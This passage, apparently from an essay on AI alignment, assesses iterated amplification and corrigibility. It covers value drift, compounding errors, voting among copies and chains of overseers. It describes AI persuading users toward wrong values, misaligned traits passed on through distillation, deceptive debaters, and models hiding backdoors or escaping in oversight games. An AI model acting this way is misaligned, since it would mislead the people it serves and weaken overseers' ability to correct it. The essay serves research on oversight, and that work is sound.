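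The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that Armstrong had defined corrigibility by what the AI brings about, while Christiano's version also concerned the AI's motives. Suppose the valet steers the billionaire towards charities with low administrative costs. Shah would call this corrigible if the valet does it because the billionaire is very frugal, though ideally the valet would first lay out the options and ask which kind of persuasion the billionaire would endorse. Shah would call the same advice incorrigible if the valet gives it because such charities are easier for the valet to evaluate.

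Shah's objection refutes the claim that corrigibility has to be about outcomes. But motives are hard to observe, as in the spam filter example, and Shah agreed that corrigibility is hard to test for in such cases. The objection also leaves the valet with power over what the billionaire will care about next year.

Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, raises a further problem with relying on tests. A shipbuilder can test a new cargo ship on a lake and fix every leak without learning whether it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To predict that, the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Gillen expects AI developers to fix all the flaws they can see and then run out of useful feedback before they reach the ones that matter, which may appear only after an AI has spent a long time doing research and improving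 itself. A corrigible AI would report any flaws it noticed, but it too would mostly be guessing about its future behaviour. Gillen thinks this approach is almost certain to fail, but bases that estimate on imagining flaws that could pass every test and admits that doing so could exaggerate the risk.

### When the user's own values move

Dai then described a case that Christiano's questions might not catch. An AI tells the user that, on its best understanding of moral philosophy, they should probably value X, and offers to go through the arguments for and against. The AI is completely honest, but it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument, and explaining them clearly also makes them very convincing. The user can ask as many questions as they like, get an honest answer to each, and still be persuaded of something wrong.

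Such an AI could defer to the original user or to the persuaded one. Dai argued that if it defers to the original user, there is no basin of attraction, because nothing pulls the AI back to what that user believed. Christiano said that it should definitely defer to the current user. Dai replied that the AI can then move the basin itself. Small errors in its idea of how the user wants their values to change "could snowball into large amounts of value drift", even if the AI remains corrigible throughout.

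We can add this to the toy model. Let u be the user's current values, measured on the same scale and starting at 0. In each round the agent moves a tenth of the way towards the user, as before, but the user also moves a tenth of the way towards the agent:

x' = x − 0.1(x − u) + e

u' = u + 0.1(x − u)

The gap between the agent's values and the user's settles at a standard deviation of about 1.7, smaller than the 2.3 we got when the user's values were fixed. But the user's values now drift, and after 100 rounds their standard deviation is almost 5 and still growing. A user who checked only whether the agent agreed with them would think the correction was working better than before.

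Christiano accepted that corrigibility doesn't solve this. His goal was an AI that changes people's values only in the way they want, so that they are no worse off than if they had reflected without it. He said people also make moral mistakes on their own, and that a corrigible AI would be careful about value drift and irreversible commitments, as they would be. Dai wanted only an AI as competent at philosophy as at science or persuasion, not one that never made moral errors. Dai also worried that caution about values might not work well if everything else was changing very fast.

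They agreed that it was worth listing these problems separately from corrigibility, but Christiano gave them a significantly lower priority. He was more worried that AI would give people access to destructive technologies, or to other AI systems that existing alignment techniques didn't cover. He also thought that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries might have had a larger unendorsed effect on people's values than AI will. Dai expected AI to have a much greater effect than other changes in communication, because most conversations between people would eventually pass through it.

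### How easily AI can change people's minds

An AI that could talk anyone into anything was hypothetical in 2018, but researchers have since measured how persuasive AI systems are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss UK policy questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters raised agreement with their side by 8.3 percentage points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

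The AI systems were probably more persuasive because they made so many checkable claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and typing speeds, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People were also very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. This is worrying for H, who would likewise have to read a great deal of material from the agents with little time to check it.

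However, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Slow, hidden persuasion seems weaker still. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects seen in studies have not appeared in the real world.

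Of these experiments, the eight-week one most closely resembles Armstrong's shared bias, and its result is somewhat reassuring. But its participants could get their news elsewhere, and the policy came up only occasionally. H would ask the agents about the decision at stake and might act on the answer the same day, before any effect could fade. These experiments also didn't use people's changed opinions to train the next AI, which is how a small shift could build up in IDA.

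An honest answer to Christiano's question about what an agent is trying to achieve would probably give H some protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. The estimated effect went in that direction on all 60 policy issues, which the researchers picked because AI persuasion worked well on them. But a biased agent that didn't intend to persuade H would have no persuasive intent to disclose.

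### Would a solution make the scheme unnecessary?

Armstrong based his last criticism on the point that if we could specify human values correctly, we could program a friendly AI to pursue them and skip the rounds of amplification and distillation. He argued similarly that once the valet knows what the billionaire truly values, being corrigible just means respecting those values and not guiding the billionaire away from them.

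But even with a correct description of human values, someone still has to train an AI to follow it, and the training might produce an agent with different goals. In his discussion with Dai, Christiano distinguished amplification, which he saw as a way to train an agent, from a specification of the agent's goal, which still has to be combined with a training method. So IDA could be useful even to people who already knew what they wanted an AI to value.

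In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Dai suggested another way corrigibility might lose its advantage. The overseer's own values may be distorted, for instance by an ideology or by a preference for advisers who agree with them. For a corrigible AI to be safe, it and the overseer would together have to move from these distorted values to better ones, which seems to require a broad basin of attraction around human values themselves. But if that basin exists, an AI that learned human values only approximately could also correct itself, so corrigibility would no longer be the only approach that can start from an approximation.

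Armstrong accepted that partial solutions might make some version of the scheme work. He was fairly optimistic that Christiano or someone else would find a principled way to prevent manipulative agents, and more worried about extracting human preferences correctly. He could imagine Amplify(H, A[10]) extracting them better than any person. A short chain, kept safe by other means, could then supply what a friendly AI needs. He said he would have written a very different post if he had thought people saw IDA this way. A commenter who worked with Ought replied that this was one of the main ideas for using IDA at Ought.

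Stopping at ten rounds would also leave less time for drift. In the toy model with no correction, the standard deviation is about 3.2 after ten rounds and 10 after a hundred.

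## Do errors compound from round to round?

A commenter on Armstrong's September 2018 post supposed that whatever makes an agent safe has a 99.9% chance of surviving each step of the induction. If the steps are independent, the chance that it survives n steps is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Many readers now associate the commenter's arithmetic with Armstrong.

The commenter also noticed a tension. A[n] can assess A[n+1] more easily if the two are close in ability, which favours many small steps, but every extra step is another chance to fail. A fixed 99.9% hides this, because it makes a small step as risky as a large one. Suppose instead that every step carries a risk of 0.1% however small it is, plus a risk that grows with the square of its size, and that a single leap over the whole distance would fail about 40% of the time. With n equal steps, the total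 risk is roughly:

0.001n + 0.4/n

That comes to 8.5% for five steps, 4% for twenty and 10.4% for a hundred. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why neither "take smaller steps" nor "take fewer steps" is good general advice.

An entry in Christiano's contest had given a more general condition that spring. In that entry, each agent answers the questions it can handle and passes unfamiliar ones down to the previous agent, with H at the bottom of the chain. The danger is that an overconfident agent answers a question it should have passed down. If level n does this with probability εₙ, the chance that the chain stays safe remains above zero as levels are added only if the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + … is finite.

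So it isn't enough for each level to be safer than the last. Suppose the first level fails 10% of the time. If level n fails with probability 10%/n, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is 47% after 1,000 levels and 24% after a million, and it keeps falling towards zero. If level n fails with probability 10%/n², the chance levels off at about 84%. (For a chain of ten rounds the infinite sum hardly matters, and the size of the first few terms is what counts.)

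The entrant doubted that anyone could meet this condition by training. To teach an agent which questions are too unfamiliar, we would need examples of the questions that later agents will raise, and those don't exist yet. How well a system detects its own limits can matter more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

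Christiano replied that the picture was slightly wrong, since H would mainly break a strange question into more ordinary pieces rather than hand it to a weaker agent. But he agreed that the questions change as the agents improve, and that the scheme needs a guarantee about questions nobody can sample yet. He accepted that an agent may guess wrongly about what H wants, and worried only that it might stop treating the guess as provisional or do something irreversibly bad in the meantime. For example, an agent may draft the wrong letter and show it to H, but sending the letter may not be acceptable. Christiano was optimistic that a model could learn never to make the errors that worried him, though he added that this "might well be the diciest part of the scheme".

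This makes each εₙ much smaller, but their sum still has to stay small. What happens after an error also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes repeated exposure, where a longer run has more opportunities to fail, from contamination, where a system reuses a faulty result, and from cascades, where one error influences several later ones. The 99.9% calculation covers only repeated exposure. In IDA, the mistakes of one group become the next agent's training data, so contamination is at least as important as repeated exposure.

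### Outvoting a bad agent

Christiano had been working on this problem since before the contest. In October 2016 he pointed out that, without countermeasures, amplification makes a system less reliable. Suppose H combines ten answers, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad answer spoils the result. The group then fails 9.6% of the time. If the next agent inherits that failure rate and H combines ten of its answers, the failure rate rises to 63%.

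His remedy was reliability amplification. Three copies of the agent discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If one copy goes wrong, the other two can hopefully recognise a good proposal and outvote the faulty copy.

A simple majority vote shows how much this could help. If three copies each fail 10% of the time, independently, at least two of them fail together with probability 3(0.1)²(0.9) + (0.1)³, or 2.8%. Now suppose that each distillation adds one percentage point of new error. If e is the error rate before a round, the rate after it is:

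e' = 3e² − 2e³ + 0.01

The error rate falls from 10% to 3.8%, then to 1.4%, and settles near 1.03%. Almost all of the remaining error comes from the latest distillation, so errors no longer build up.

This leaves out the damage amplification does. Suppose H again combines ten answers per round, but three copies now vote on each answer. If distillation adds half a percentage point each time, the error rate settles at about 0.6%. If distillation adds a full point, the error rate never settles. Starting from 1%, it reaches 2% after five rounds and is still below 4% after ten, but by the fourteenth it is above 50%. Someone who tested only the first ten agents would see a slow rise that seemed manageable.

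Christiano's general requirement was that voting must restore more reliability than amplification takes away, without using up all the capability that amplification adds. He thought this was quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing", and that if it failed, cascading errors could well be fatal to the approach.

He also listed ways in which the problem is harder than ordinary fault-tolerant computing, where all the working machines agree on one right answer. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one, a vote may not get the failure rate below 1%. A plan with many steps makes this worse, because the copies must agree on a shared plan that any of them could continue if another failed. The copies must also be about equally capable, since one malicious superintelligence could easily get its way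 in a discussion with two well-meaning humans. Criticising each other's proposals also leaves the copies less time to work on the problem.

A commenter on the proposal pointed out that voting makes failure more likely on any question where most copies fail. Christiano's model seemed to avoid this by assuming that any copy might occasionally go bad, whatever the question. The commenter couldn't see what would cause such failures, and I think that's a fair complaint. If particular inputs cause them, the same input will probably make several copies fail at once.

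### Errors the copies share

The majority calculation depends heavily on the votes being independent. If each pair of N votes has correlation ρ, together they carry about as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. When ρ is 0.2, a hundred copies are equivalent to about five independent votes, and adding more copies never raises the total above five. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies this formula to repeated samples from one language model. The samples' errors are correlated because some questions are harder than others, and with enough samples, voting gives the right answer only on questions where that is the model's most common answer.

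*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls the worst case "confabulation consensus", where many agents reach the same wrong answer by similar reasoning. This may happen because of shared training, the wording of the prompt, or the agents' influence on each other. If a hidden bias makes every copy wrong in the same way 1% of the time, the error rate stays at least 1% however many copies H consults.

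The contest entrant lucarade based an argument on errors of this kind and, unlike most of the work discussed below, responded to Armstrong directly. Lucarade accepted his criticism that corrigibility is ill-defined, but set aside several of his other worries by assuming that the overseers are corrigible, that the agents can't coordinate and that reliability amplification works as intended. Lucarade argued that IDA would still fail, partly through "hidden error amplification". Voting removes the errors an aligned agent can identify, but a small error that no copy can identify remains. In the next round, that error appears in thousands of copies and affects each one's work differently. Distillation then trains all these variants into the next agent.

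According to lucarade, such errors would arise because each new agent sees what H decides but not the memories behind the decision, so it attributes the decision to the wrong causes. The agent learns how a corrigible person behaves without learning what corrigibility is. Voting then keeps each agent close to the previous agent's slightly corrupted version, and nothing pulls it back towards the original.

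The last point seems right to me, and it limits any scheme in which copies check one another. The claim that hidden errors must grow is weaker. Lucarade gave no rate of growth, and an error that affects thousands of pieces of work in different ways might become easier to spot.

There is now evidence that distillation can pass on traits that people can't see in the training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues prompted a language model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a second copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another version, the first model was misaligned, and the second gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect,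 which they called subliminal learning, largely disappeared when the two models had different base models.

Armstrong said little about the distillation step beyond a remark about noise, but this experiment is a reason to examine it more closely. A developer running IDA might well train each new agent from the same base model as the last to save money, which is the condition under which hidden traits spread. Using a different base model is an obvious precaution. But the experiment involved a single transfer, so it doesn't show whether a trait would grow or fade over ten transfers.

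### Splitting up long tasks

OpenAI's work on summarising books, published by Jeff Wu and colleagues in 2021, was an early large test of the amplification side. A model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until it had one for the whole book. People could judge each small step without reading the book. Readers who knew the whole book gave the final summaries 6 out of 7 about 5% of the time and 5 out of 7 about 15% of the time, while human-written summaries averaged about 6. The method could handle whole novels, but most of the summaries were well below human quality. The experiment tested whether a task can still be done well when it is split up and the results are combined, but it did not involve a sequence of ever more capable agents.

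Much longer chains now work in favourable conditions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models working alone had gone wrong after a few hundred at most. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent that saw only what it needed for that move, and sampled answers until one was a set number of votes ahead of every other. They also threw out badly formatted replies, because they suspected these often came with bad reasoning. The system made all the moves without an error, using relatively small models.

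If each sample is right with probability p and all the wrong ones agree with each other, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

When p is 99%, a lead of three votes leaves about one error in 970,000 moves and roughly a one-in-three chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99%, because the error rate falls exponentially with the lead, k, while the number of moves stays the same.

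This is impressive evidence that reliability amplification works when the right answer is also the most likely one at every step. *LEAD* (2026) describes a puzzle where that condition fails. In Checkers Jumping, two sets of pieces have to swap places, and the errors are concentrated in a few hard moves. The same kind of voting, with a lead of three, was not enough. The formula explains why, since an agent that picks the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move the other 60% would be right only 23% of the time after voting. The researchers got further by letting the agents look several moves ahead before committing to a move, which gave them a chance to notice a bad one.

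The Hanoi agents also voted without talking to each other, while Christiano's copies argue before they vote. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents a mathematical theory that fits the Hanoi result, but it excludes general debate between language models, where messages can be persuasive and "sometimes confidently wrong". H's work is much closer to debate than to Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues also started with a known way to divide the task into steps, whereas in IDA H has to find one. Their system completed one very long task without training a successor, so the result doesn't show whether safety survives a change of agent.

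### Chains of overseers

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models usually did better than their supervisors, though not as well as they would have with correct labels. The researchers also tried a chain in which each model supervised a slightly stronger one. This helped considerably on chess puzzles but made little or no difference on language tasks. So errors don't necessarily grow when a model learns from a weaker one, and extra steps can help. However, the chess puzzles had correct answers, and none of the models was trying to mislead its supervisor.

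Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, looked at the adversarial case. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop another AI from deceiving it or escaping. They gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles and measured how these rose with its general ability. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability:

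p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

They then calculated what would happen if people used a trusted model to oversee a stronger one, then trusted that stronger model to oversee a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the individual chances. For a final AI 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the best possible chains gave these results:

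| Game | What the overseer does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Finds the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spots malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In every game, success tended to become less likely as the final AI got stronger.

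In these calculations, the best step size depends on how hard oversight is, so a developer would have to know that before choosing a chain. When the game strongly favours the overseer and both roles benefit equally from general ability, the best chain has about one step for every 174 points. When the game favours the opponent, a single step is best, because extra steps only add chances to lose. Engels and colleagues also considered the case where people have to repeat the whole process. If each chain has a 10% chance of ending in permanent loss of control, the chance that people are still in control falls below half after seven chains.

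These are the most relevant numbers for Armstrong's problem, but I wouldn't treat them as forecasts. The researchers ran only single steps and multiplied the results, and they say that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors worse or better. They told the models to be deceptive, and the models are now more than a year old. They cite Christiano's 2018 paper for one of the methods they are modelling, but they don't cite Armstrong.

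In a real chain, anyone correcting one agent would also have to correct what later agents had inherited from it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, still lists this among the things researchers need to track across successive systems.

### Later work on Christiano's programme

In 2020, Evan Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. He asked whether each proposal's training goal was good, whether the resulting model would pursue that goal, and whether the method could compete with less careful ones on training cost and performance. He considered amplification only in combination with other safeguards. In one version, H uses an amplified copy of the model to inspect it at intervals during training, and in another, the developers search for situations in which it would behave unacceptably.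 The safeguards are there because a model could learn to imitate a trustworthy group perfectly in training and still have goals of its own. This problem with distillation is more serious than the noise Armstrong mentioned.

Later that year, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments. In experiments on debate, in which two debaters argue and a person judges, they found that a dishonest debater could defend a false conclusion with a long argument containing a mistake that the honest debater couldn't find.

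An overseer in IDA could have the same difficulty. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is wrong, but nobody can tell which. If H asks about any step, an honest agent will say it is 99.9% likely to be right. H can check every step this way and get a well-calibrated answer each time, and the conclusion will still be unsupported. Voting doesn't help, because none of the copies can find the mistake. H could refuse to trust long arguments, but would then have to reject the sound ones too.

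Christiano then turned to a problem he called eliciting latent knowledge, which he set out with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu in December 2021. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond that people can see only through a camera. A thief might tamper with the camera so the diamond still seems to be there, and the AI might know this. The aim is to train the AI to say what it knows. But on every case people can check, an AI that does this gets the same score as one that says whatever a person watching the screen would believe, so ordinary training may produce either one.

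This change of focus isn't a concession to Armstrong, since the problem arises for any AI that knows more than the people training it, even if they train it only once. But the problem does make it less useful to have many copies check one another. If each copy has learned to report what H would believe, they will all agree that the diamond is safe.
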